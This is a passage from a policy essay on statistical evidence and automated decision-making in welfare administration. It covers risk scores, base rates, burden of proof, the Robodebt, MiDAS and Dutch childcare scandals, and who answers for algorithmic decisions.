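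Schauer shows that even individual evidence relies on statistics, but a payslip and a fraud score are still different kinds of evidence. The payslip relies on a generalisation about payroll records to connect a record of this worker's wages to the wages themselves, whereas the score relies on a generalisation about people who have two jobs and move often.

Chiao also rejects sensitivity as the test of whether evidence tracks the truth. Sensitivity depends on what would have happened in one imagined case, whereas a legal system should care how often its methods give the right answer over many cases. Doctors judge a test by the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears. Among the 100 prisoners, the rule "anyone who was in the yard is guilty" detects all 99 attackers but does not clear the one innocent prisoner. The same rule clears 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent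 people when it is applied to a whole town made up of the prisoners and 9,900 other residents.

The second result looks impressive only if the other residents were suspects, and Chiao accepts that clearing people whom nobody suspected does not count in a rule's favor. An agency should apply the same restriction to its own figures, because it is easy for a fraud model to correctly clear 60,000 recipients with no earnings.

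The stronger part of the argument is that acquitting all 100 prisoners frees 99 attackers to protect one innocent man. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. It cannot be infinitely worse, or no court could ever convict anyone. Chiao adds that an innocent person who spends years in prison is wronged just as much if the mistake came from a witness rather than from statistics.

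Requiring individual proof can also protect the state from challenges by the people it governs. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia, relied on a study which found that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive the death penalty. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him 5–4 because he had not shown that any official discriminated in his own case. Recipients who believe that a model is biased will usually have the same kind of evidence. The Amsterdam figures on wrongly flagged groups, for example, revealed a pattern that no single applicant's file could have shown. A person can consistently oppose using statistics to decide an individual's case and still accept them as evidence about a policy.

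Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that refusing to use statistics can itself be unjust when no better evidence exists. British workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, had often breathed the dust while working for several negligent employers. Doctors could not determine which employer's dust had caused the disease, so every claim would have failed under the ordinary rules. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), Britain's highest court let workers recover damages from an employer that had materially increased the risk. California's Supreme Court had dealt with a similar gap in the evidence in 1980. Women had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, and decades later they could not prove which company had made the pills. The court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market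 share.

Ross would extend this to the bus case. Suppose the injury is worth $100,000, and Blue Bus runs 65 percent of the buses and Red Bus 35 percent. If each company pays its share, Red Bus wrongly loses $35,000 if a blue bus caused the accident, and Blue Bus wrongly loses $65,000 if a red bus did. Dismissing the claim leaves the victim $100,000 short either way. This calculation treats a dollar wrongly taken from a company as equal to a dollar wrongly denied to a victim. That is reasonable in a civil case between an injured pedestrian and a bus company, but it would not be reasonable between a household on the invented benefit and the agency that pays it.

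### One person in two groups

Any statistical inference about a person depends on which group the agency compares them with, and everybody belongs to many groups. This is the reference class problem. Take a recipient with two jobs who has sent in payslips with every report for three years, and suppose last year's figures were as follows:

| Group | Recipients | Under-reported | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
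| More than one job | 20,000 | 3,000 | 15% |
| Payslips with every report | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Both | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

The recipient's risk is 15 percent by the first row and 1 percent by the second. An agency that investigates everyone above 10 percent would investigate this person only if it used the first row.

Combining the groups does not solve the problem, because the 2,000 people in the last row still differ in age, employer and much else. Each detail the agency adds makes the group more like the recipient but leaves fewer people from whom to calculate a risk. If only the recipient is left, the risk is either 0 or 100 percent, and the agency would have to investigate the recipient to find out which. A statistical model has the same problem, because its designers still choose which details to record.

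Charles Shonubi smuggled heroin through New York's Kennedy airport on eight trips. His sentence depended on the total amount, but officials had weighed only what he carried on the last trip. The trial judge estimated the rest from the amounts seized from other Nigerian couriers at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but nobody proposed basing the estimate on smugglers who had that job. The appeal court rejected the judge's estimate in 1997 because the figures were about drug trafficking in general and not about him.

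Chiao replies that courts can't avoid choosing reference classes. To treat like cases alike, a judge has to decide which features make two cases alike and ignore the rest. That is true, but a judge states the comparison in open court, where the defendant can propose a better one. The recipient in the table can do the same only if the agency discloses the group it used and accepts evidence that it was the wrong one.

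### When software produces individual evidence

Some software does more than place people in groups. Schmidt and colleagues discuss Martell Chubbs, a California man convicted in 2016 of a murder committed in 1977. A program called TrueAllele had compared his DNA with a sample from the scene and calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the sample was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person.

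Schmidt and colleagues judge statistical evidence by a test from the philosopher Martin Smith. Evidence gives a conclusion what Smith calls normic support if, given that evidence, the conclusion could be false only with some special explanation. If a video shows a prisoner hitting a guard but he is innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as tampering. If the only evidence is that 99 of 100 prisoners joined an attack, no special explanation is needed for his being the one who stayed out. Smith doubted that DNA statistics could pass this test, since an unlikely match can happen by chance. Schmidt and colleagues answer that the best explanation of the match is that Chubbs left the DNA, because the alternative requires a second person and an enormous coincidence.

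Schmidt and colleagues' conclusion depends on TrueAllele's figure, which they assume to be correct. An earlier laboratory had estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match the sample. If that estimate is applied to the roughly 800,000 people Schmidt and colleagues treat as possible suspects, about 80 would match by chance, and the match alone would make it only about 1 percent likely that the DNA was Chubbs's. TrueAllele's calculation makes a chance match far less likely, but the program's code was a trade secret.

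The same reasoning helps to classify an agency's software. A program that compares the worker's report of $150 with a payroll record of $400 produces individual evidence, because if the worker really earned $150, something must explain the record, and an officer can find out what. If a worker with a fraud score of 0.9 reported correctly, there is no discrepancy to explain, because 10 percent of people with the same details also reported correctly.

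### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 that he had a right to an individualised sentence, and that a program used in his sentencing described people like him rather than him individually. Prosecutors had charged him over a drive-by shooting, and he had admitted two lesser offences. The program, COMPAS, classed him as likely to reoffend, and the judge referred to this when imposing a six-year sentence.

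The court accepted that COMPAS compared Loomis with a group and did not predict what he in particular would do. But it upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about him and would have imposed the same sentence without the score. It also ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing them must warn judges about the scores' limits.

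The compromise is hard to apply because a judge who has seen a high score can't easily tell how much it influenced the sentence. Schmidt and colleagues worry that judges will rely on an apparently objective score and neglect what they know about the person. The score was also far weaker evidence than the 99 percent in the prison yard. Jorgensen reports that the company that sells COMPAS put its overall accuracy at 68 percent, and researchers got comparable results from a simple formula that used seven facts about each defendant.

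Schmidt and colleagues would instead base a severe sentence on individual evidence, such as a relative's account that the offender has been in a downward spiral for years. This is the weakest part of their argument. Relatives may be wrong or hold a grudge, and their predictions also rely on how people usually behave. If those predictions were less accurate than the score, more people would spend needless years in prison. But a relative's account at least concerns things the offender did and can dispute.

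### Punishment, debts, benefits and triage

All the objections apply to punishment. A conviction for benefit fraud also requires dishonesty, and a model that predicts under-reporting does not measure dishonesty. Ross defends relying on bare statistics only in civil law, where wrongly holding someone liable is about as bad as wrongly rejecting a claim.

Debt recovery is closer to a civil case, where a claim need only be more likely true than not. A score of 0.9 would seem to meet that standard easily. But the argument from asbestos and DES depends on better evidence being unavailable, and a payslip would usually settle what the café worker earned. Chiao's concern for accuracy also favors the payslip, which is more reliable than the score. If the payslips no longer exist, the agency may be partly to blame because it waited years to question the payment. Ross argues that a party responsible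 for a gap in the evidence should bear at least some of the loss. That principle could even help a recipient whose employer has closed and left no records. The agency might fairly estimate the earnings from similar jobs when the alternative is to pay nothing.

Whether statistics can justify a decision about a person's benefits depends largely on the legal criterion. The invented benefit depends on what a person earned, and home care depends on what help a person needs now. Statistics about similar people do not establish either fact, though they may suggest where to look. Santa Clara's housing tool is different because its criterion is itself a prediction of who will use costly services. Chiao notes that courts readily accept statistics when the legal question is about probability, as it is in a bail hearing. Critics of the housing tool therefore have to object to the criterion itself, and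 to people losing a home because of facts they could not control.

The case for using group statistics is strongest in triage, when an agency is choosing whom to investigate. In the earlier example, the agency investigated 4,000 recipients with high scores and found that 2,000 had under-reported. Because 5 percent of all recipients had under-reported, 4,000 random checks would have found about 200. To find 2,000, the agency would have had to check about 40,000 people, about 38,000 of whom had reported correctly. Without the score, the agency would therefore make many more needless checks to find the same number of under-reporters, although it would spread those checks evenly.

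Bolinger's conditions for closing an inquiry do not apply to an investigation, because an investigation does not settle anything. Jorgensen's conditions still matter, because people with two jobs would have to find their payslips far more often than others, for a reason they cannot reasonably change. The agency can reduce that burden by leaving out factors like this, limiting how often it checks the same person and reserving some checks for a random sample. It must also keep paying while it checks. If it stops the money as soon as the score is high, the recipient has lost the benefit because of what other people did, even if the agency calls that stage an investigation.

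## Establishing the facts of the individual case

A risk score can give an agency a good reason to ask for someone's payslips, but it can't show what they contain. As a working rule, an agency may open an inquiry because of a statistic, but it needs evidence about the person to make a determination. Whoever bears the legal burden of proof must produce that evidence.

The philosophical arguments about group statistics support this rule, and so does the harm that mistakes cause. Someone wrongly selected for a check may lose an evening looking for payslips, but a wrong determination can cost them a month's rent, and nobody is likely to find the error unless they appeal.

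The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Someone who applies for the invented benefit normally has to show that they qualify. When the agency later demands money back, it is making the claim, so it should have to show that the person owes the money. It may still require the café worker to hand over payslips, and it may penalise a refusal. But if the worker ignores the letter, the agency has learned nothing new about what the worker earned. The agency can reasonably treat the silence as some added support for a payroll record that already shows $400 for the fortnight, but not as evidence of a figure that the record doesn't contain.

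### When a rule can replace individual proof

An agency can settle some facts by general rule instead of proving them afresh for each person. American disability benefits go only to people who can do neither their former work nor any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. Until 1978 the government relied on vocational experts, who testified at hearings about whether suitable jobs existed. Critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government then published a grid that sorts claimants by physical ability, age, education and work experience. For each combination, the grid gives a fixed answer on whether enough jobs exist.

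Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition, applied for benefits in 1979. A judge within the agency found that she was 52, had a limited education, had held unskilled jobs and could still do light work. Under the grid, jobs existed for someone with that combination, so he rejected her claim. An appeal court thought the government should have identified particular jobs that she could do.

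The US Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) reversed that decision. The Court held that Campbell's own abilities were a question of historic fact, which the agency had to decide on evidence at a hearing. Whether jobs existed for people with those abilities was a general question with the same answer for all of them, so the agency could settle it "as fairly through rulemaking" as by calling an expert each time. The government had received about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981, and more than 250,000 of them needed a hearing. Arguing about the job market at each one would have taken a great deal of time.

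The grid had two safeguards. The government had adopted it through public rulemaking, where people could challenge its account of the job market, and claimants could offer evidence that it did not fit them. Under the regulations, a rule applied only if it described the claimant accurately, and judges were not to apply the age bands mechanically in borderline cases. Campbell later reapplied, and the agency found her disabled from January 1981. Her health may have worsened by then, so the later finding does not show that the first decision was wrong.

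By the same reasoning, the invented agency could use a rule to set an exchange rate for wages earned abroad, because the rate is the same for everyone, but not to determine what the café worker earned in the first fortnight of March.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a general assumption to decide what individuals had earned. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, and according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Under social security law, each payment depended on the person's income in that fortnight, and recipients reported their income every fortnight. But the tax office held income totals for much longer periods, often a whole year.

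Justice Bernard Murphy described the process in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021):

1. The welfare department obtained a person's employment income from the tax office.
2. Software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
3. It compared these averages with the income the person had reported.
4. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter requiring the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline.
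5. If the person did not explain the difference, the system treated the averages as their real earnings and raised a debt.

The first four steps were a poor form of triage. The fifth step turned suspicion into a finding without any new evidence.

The invented benefit shows what goes wrong. Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then stops work and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The student correctly reports no earnings and receives $550 each time, or $7,150 in all. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which imputes $1,000 to each:

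payment at $1,000 = $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $125

false debt = 13 × ($550 − $125) = 13 × $425 = $5,525

The student owes nothing but gets a bill for 77 percent of the benefit. The annual total is accurate, so an officer who checked it with the employer would find no mistake.

Averaging can also hide real debts. A recipient who claims all year, earns $650 in each of six fortnights and reports none of it has received $1,500 too much. Spread over the year, the $3,900 comes to $150 a fortnight, which is the most a recipient can earn before the benefit is reduced, so the software would find no debt.

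Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed government data for the royal commission, found that hardly any recipients had the steady earnings that might have made the method defensible. He reported on Austaxpolicy that, among recipients who had earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with around 5 percent of those on the main unemployment and student payments and between 5 and 10 percent of those on parenting payments. More than 80 percent of the people with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady earnings.

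### A debt larger than the benefit

Deanna Amato brought the test case that ended the scheme. Much like the student in the example, she had worked full time for the first half of a financial year and then become a student. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), which her lawyers based largely on facts agreed with the government, she received A$2,882.20 in student payments over five fortnights in 2012. Six years later the department demanded A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10. The alleged debt was larger than the whole benefit because the department had counted an extra fortnight for which it had paid her nothing.

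The department had written to an old address, and she had not answered its calls. It took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87 before she knew about the debt. When she contacted the department in February 2019, an officer removed the extra fortnight but kept the averaging. After she sued, the department used its legal powers to get records from her employer and bank, and found that she owed nothing. It could have used the same powers before it sent the first demand.

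Recipients may know best when they worked, which is a good reason to write to them but a much weaker reason to treat an unanswered letter as proof, especially when the letter concerns casual shifts from several years ago. Murphy noted that people often had great difficulty getting old payslips and statements from former employers. Recipients had also already provided this information in their fortnightly reports, and the government admitted that it had not taken Amato's reports into account when it calculated her debt.

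### What the courts found

In November 2019 the government consented to orders in Amato's favour. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes Justice Jennifer Davies's finding that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly. Carney identifies three legal faults in the scheme: it used average income where the law required actual fortnightly income, it reversed the burden of proof, and it failed to apply the correct standard of proof. Under the statute, a payment became a debt only if the person had not been entitled to it, but Robodebt made people prove their entitlement.

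The declarations that Murphy made in 2021 cover only debts for which the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate, so they do not ban averaging altogether. If a contract and a few payslips showed that someone earned the same wage all year, dividing the total by the number of fortnights would be a reasonable way to calculate each fortnight's income.

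Murphy's treatment of another group shows the difference between triage and determination even more clearly. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action had debts that the department had calculated largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. They argued that their debts were tainted because an unlawful process had prompted them to supply it. Murphy thought this argument would probably fail. On this view, a bad reason for starting an inquiry does not necessarily invalidate a debt that rests on good evidence. These cases also suggest that the tax data had some value as a lead, because some people had been overpaid.

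Under the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Carney, citing the royal commission, gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, probably because the two sources differ on what the scheme included.

Department lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and by the end of May 2017 about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected it. Which officials should have acted on those warnings is a question of responsibility as well as evidence. The royal commission's overview, quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, described people who "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", and some people took their own lives.

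### What Robodebt cost

The government promised to refund everything it had recovered, and in November 2020 it agreed to pay a further A$112 million. The court approved that settlement in June 2021. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, which led to an appeal and a new settlement in September 2025. The Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million in legal costs.

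About 125,000 people have registered for the Robodebt class action settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Many who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring them more. Relatives and others close to a person who died can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death and they suffered a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. People whose debts came only from information they supplied themselves still get nothing. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028.

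The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to include about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. Without those debts, the total is about A$1.4 billion, made up of refunds and the two settlements. The government had expected the package of measures containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

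### How often a flag is right

Robodebt's arithmetic was crude, but a good statistical model can also put thousands of innocent people under suspicion. Suppose that 2 percent of the invented benefit's 100,000 recipients claim wrongly. A model catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim wrongly | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
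| Claim correctly | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are correct, or about 25 percent. A 5 percent error rate among people who claim correctly sounds small, but there are 49 times as many of them as there are people who claim wrongly. This is the base-rate problem. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

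where b is the share of all recipients who claim wrongly, c is the share of them that the model catches, and f is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags.

The model's supplier could truthfully advertise 94.7 percent accuracy, because the model classifies 94,700 of 100,000 people correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate. Trial results can also mislead an agency. If 10 percent of the people in the trial had claimed wrongly, 64 percent of the same model's flags would have been correct. An agency that tests a model on files its staff already considered suspicious should therefore expect a much smaller share of the flags to be correct when the model scores everybody.

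Suppose the agency writes to all 6,500 people and raises a debt against anyone who doesn't reply. If 30 percent fail to reply, both among those who claimed correctly and among those who didn't, the agency raises 1,950 debts, of which 1,470 are false. The proportion of false accusations doesn't change, because silence is equally common in both groups. Even if people who had claimed wrongly were twice as likely to stay silent, about 60 percent of the debts would still be false. The agency can reduce this share only by getting evidence that differs more between the two groups, such as dated pay records, which differ far more than replies do.

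### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, produced findings of dishonesty as well as debt from missing information. The system compared claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. The agency asked employers to list earnings for each of the 13 weeks in a quarter, but when they didn't, the software spread the total evenly across all 13, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described. Someone who earned $5,200 in six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have earned $400 in every week of the claim.

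A false discrepancy like this shows, at most, that the agency may have overpaid somebody. Fraud under Michigan law required an intentional misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS sent people a questionnaire and found fraud if they failed to return it or selected certain multiple-choice answers, according to a summary of the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The wage report provided no evidence of intent, and neither did an unreturned form, since people miss letters for many innocent reasons.

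The 93 percent error rate that Ng reports comes from an early stage of the state's review. By January 2017 the state had examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The completed review gives a better picture, because it covers 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
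| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public (2017) reported the case numbers and the reversal rate for the computer's findings, and MIRS News Service reported the reversal rate for cases that went to an investigator. Together these figures imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of all the cases. The agency conducted this review itself, and an independent auditor might have reached different totals, but an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

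The investigators' record is also poor. In an interim statement about cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed much of the problem to averaging quarterly earnings, which it had done in 72 percent of the reversed cases (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). An investigator who starts from an averaged figure will probably repeat the software's error unless somebody asks the employer when the person worked. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

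### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole benefit for the year. A mother who had received €10,000 and could document all but €300 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The authority did this to tens of thousands of families, and many fell deeply into debt.

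Some families came under suspicion because of a group they belonged to. In one investigation, the authority stopped payments to parents who used a childminding agency that it suspected of fraud. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and criticised the authority for stopping their payments before establishing the facts of each case. The authority also selected applications for checks using a risk model, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

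A fairer model would have changed which parents the authority checked, but those parents would still have faced the same all-or-nothing rule. The missing €300 was evidence of a real gap in the parent's paperwork, but not evidence that the parent had no right to the other €9,700 or so of support. An agency therefore needs evidence for the amount of a debt as well as for its existence. The highest administrative court accepted the harsh reading of the law for years and reversed itself only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

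### Errors in matching and reading records

Many of these errors would disappear if agencies used dated payroll records instead of averages, but those records can also be wrong. If the invented agency's software matches one recipient in a thousand to somebody else's record, 100 people have a stranger's wages on file. Recipients find matching errors especially hard to disprove because they have no payslips from a job they never had. A correctly matched record can also include payments that the statute does not count as earnings, such as a reimbursed train fare.

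The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended legal advice on every stage of the data exchange between the tax office and the welfare agency, and proper documentation of each step in their matching programs. It also recommended that the welfare agency record the basis for the assumptions behind any new compliance measure. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government told parliament that outside lawyers had confirmed that the agencies' exchanges of payroll data complied with the law. That confirmation doesn't show how often the matches are right. To find out, the agencies would have to check a random sample of matches against original records.

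Agencies have also started to use AI to extract facts from documents. The US Social Security Administration's IMAGEN tool, for example, helps staff find relevant evidence in long medical records. Using software to find a passage is fairly safe if an officer then reads it, but the risk is greater when the software copies a number straight into a payment calculation.

A low error rate for each item can still leave a mistake in most files. Suppose a language model reads four items from each payslip (the name, employer, pay period and gross pay) and gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it reads 92 percent of payslips without a mistake. Over a year of 26 payslips, only about 12 percent of recipients would have a file with no errors. Some errors, such as a misspelled employer's name, would be harmless, but others could change what a person is paid. If a payslip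 shows $400 for the fortnight and $4,800 for the year to date, a model that picks the second number would reduce the café worker's payment to zero.

Simple arithmetic can catch many such mistakes, because the year-to-date total should rise by the amount of each new payslip. Missing information is harder to catch, since a language model may fill a gap with a plausible number. The agency should instruct the model to leave missing items blank and to link each value to its place on the page. Before launch, the agency should also measure the error rate on its own documents by having two officers independently read a random sample and comparing their answers with the model's. The sample should include phone photos of crumpled payslips, since many recipients will send them.

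### What the file should contain

In the invented example, the café worker reported $150, but the payroll record shows $400. Before the agency raises a debt against the worker, an officer should be able to complete each row of the following table.

| Check | What to record | The café worker's file |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who made the record, and for what purpose | The employer's payroll, made to pay wages and report tax |
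| Date | When the person did the work, as well as when the employer paid for it | Paid on 14 March; the record does not show the dates of the shifts |
| Match quality | Which details agree and which do not | Tax number and date of birth agree; the surname has a different spelling |
| The person's answer | What the person said, and what the officer did to check it | $250 was for shifts in the previous fortnight; the employer's roster confirms this |
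| What would change the result | Any fact that would reduce or cancel the debt | Moving $250 to the previous fortnight |

From the payroll record alone, the debt appeared to be $125. Suppose the worker earned nothing else in the previous fortnight and had reported no earnings for it. Once the officer moves the $250 to that fortnight, the worker's earnings for the current fortnight are $150, as reported, and there is no overpayment for it. In the previous fortnight the worker earned $250, which is $100 above the allowance, so the agency overpaid the worker by $50, which is the correct debt.

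The officer should fill in the last row before contacting the worker, because it shows what to ask. If the officer asks the worker to confirm their income, the worker may just repeat the figure they have already given. A more specific question, such as "When did you work the shifts that your employer paid for on 14 March?", can be answered in one phone call. If the worker doesn't answer, the officer can ask the employer. If neither can answer, the date is still missing, and the agency has not yet shown that the worker owes $125.

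## Naming the official who answers for the decision

The officer who checked the café worker's file can answer for a debt of $50, because the employer's roster supports it. If nobody had called the employer and the agency had demanded $125, the officer's name would still be on the letter. But the mistake would come from a choice about pay dates that the officer didn't make, may not have known about and perhaps could not have changed.

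### How responsibility gets lost

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, described the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. People tend to blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, which Thompson thought let individuals off too easily. He asked what each official had contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance excuses an official only if they had no duty to find out.

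At the invented agency, an analyst wrote "use income from the payroll feed", a programmer picked the payment date, a tester tested the code only on people paid fortnightly, and a manager approved the launch. The programmer has a fair excuse if nobody explained what "earned" means in the statute, but the manager has a poor one because asking a lawyer to read the specification was part of the manager's job.

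When an agency buys its software, the supplier that knows how the program works is outside the government and owes the public no explanation. The agency does owe one, but may not know enough to give it. Officials in Arkansas were in this position when they told a court that they did not understand their own home-care algorithm.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully foresee what it will do after training, so sometimes nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

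The responsibility gap is narrower than it sounds, at least in government. Although nobody at the invented agency could predict that the fraud model would give the café worker 0.9, anybody who had read the test results could predict that it would wrongly flag thousands of people. Officials still decided to use the model and decided what would happen to the people it flagged, and they can answer for both choices. A rule-based system leaves no gap, because a person wrote the rule.

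The more common danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. In 2019, the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a signal to close a valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who had trusted the panel. A benefits officer who reads out a result over the phone is in a similar position, as is a nurse who has to tell a family how many hours of care a formula allows.

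### Busuioc on algorithms and accountability

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), public administration scholar Madalina Busuioc started from Bovens's definition of accountability and argued that algorithms can damage every stage of it, from finding out what happened to imposing consequences.

Courts and legislatures have always known less than the agencies they oversee. With a complex or proprietary algorithm, the agency may also know less than its supplier, and the supplier may not be able to explain why the model gave a particular result. Officials then struggle to justify the result, because citing the score does not justify it. If no one can determine what went wrong, it is hard to impose a sanction or repair the harm. Busuioc therefore wanted public bodies to prefer interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and not to use trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

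Her account explains a good deal, but it may put too much weight on complexity. Australia's aged-care tool, the subject of the worst recent dispute over responsibility, uses a formula that experts could check line by line. Most of the obstacles there came from decisions about what to publish and who could override the result.

### Acting in the minister's name

Long before software, British courts had to decide how one minister could be responsible for thousands of decisions. In 1942 an official in the works ministry requisitioned a food factory for wartime use. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene reasoned that no minister could personally attend to so many functions, so the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own.

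This is the *Carltona* principle. Lord Greene made it conditional on the minister answering to Parliament for what officials do, including for choosing somebody too junior for an important decision. The principle also has legal limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the statute required the minister to consider Adams's detention personally and no one could show that the minister had done so.

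An official acting under *Carltona* uses the minister's power in the minister's name. A delegate decides in their own name, using a power that the minister or agency head has formally handed over, usually in writing. Australian agencies rely heavily on delegates, so a letter about a benefit normally reports a decision made by a real person.

Statutes can treat a computer's output as an official's decision, but Lord Greene's reasoning applies poorly to software. A minister can question an official, promote a better one or remove a bad one, and the official can warn the minister that an instruction looks unlawful, but none of this applies to software. Legally attributing 2.6 million payments a year to one agency head is useful only if people below the agency head know what the system is doing and have the power to fix it.

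### A chain of named roles

The invented agency could settle this before launch by naming a person for each role below. The guiding rule is that officials answer for what they can know and change. Anyone who takes away an official's power to change a result should answer for the results that the official would have changed.

| Role | Must know | Must be able to change | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
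| Minister | What the system decides, who loses by it, and any doubts about its legality | The policy, the budget, and the decision to automate | The policy and its effects, before Parliament |
| Agency head | Whether the system is lawful, how often it errs, and who holds each role below | Whether the system runs at all | Legality, staffing, and honest advice to the minister |
| System owner | Every version, its test results, complaints and overrides | Releases and settings, including a pause or a return to an older version | How the whole system performs, including the vendor's part |
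| Author of the business rules | What the statute means and what each data field measures | The wording of each coded rule | Each interpretation of the law, with written reasons |
| Vendor | How the software works and its known faults | The code, on the agency's instructions | Defects, and records that let the agency explain a result |
| Delegate | The person's evidence and the rule that produced the result | The result in this case | The determination |

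In the pay-date example, whoever wrote the business rules would have to record why the code uses payment dates. A lawyer reading that note would probably object. If the error still got through, a delegate could pay the recipient the missing $75 and report the fault to the system owner, who would look for the other 10,000 people affected. The owner could not blame the vendor for choosing the date, because the owner answers for the vendor's work. The contract therefore has to give the agency access to the code, the logs and someone who can explain them.

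One person may hold two roles in a small agency, but the delegate should not have to answer for both the rule and the case, because an officer with 60 files a day can't also audit a database.

Canada's directive on automated decisions already does something like this by assigning the duties to a particular rank, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The risk is that this official will be blamed for faults that the minister would not fund them to fix. British practice on public spending offers a remedy. If a department's most senior official thinks a proposal is improper or poor value, they can ask for a written direction, and the minister then takes responsibility for going ahead. A system owner who is refused another three months of testing could likewise get the refusal in writing, including the name of the person who made it.

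Naming officials will make some of them cautious, and caution can delay a system that would help. This drawback is modest if officials answer for the care they took rather than for every error that follows.

### How Australia's aged-care tool classifies people

The Integrated Assessment Tool shows what happens when a delegate's power does not match their responsibility. Since November 2025 it has determined how much help older Australians get through Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and physiotherapy. The programme has eight levels of ongoing funding, from roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

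An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers, using one or more of 11 clinical tests as needed. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers that it released under freedom of information law, the algorithm then considers three things:

1. what the person can and can't do;
2. how well the person's needs are already being met;
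3. "compounding factors" that make one case more complex than another with similar needs.

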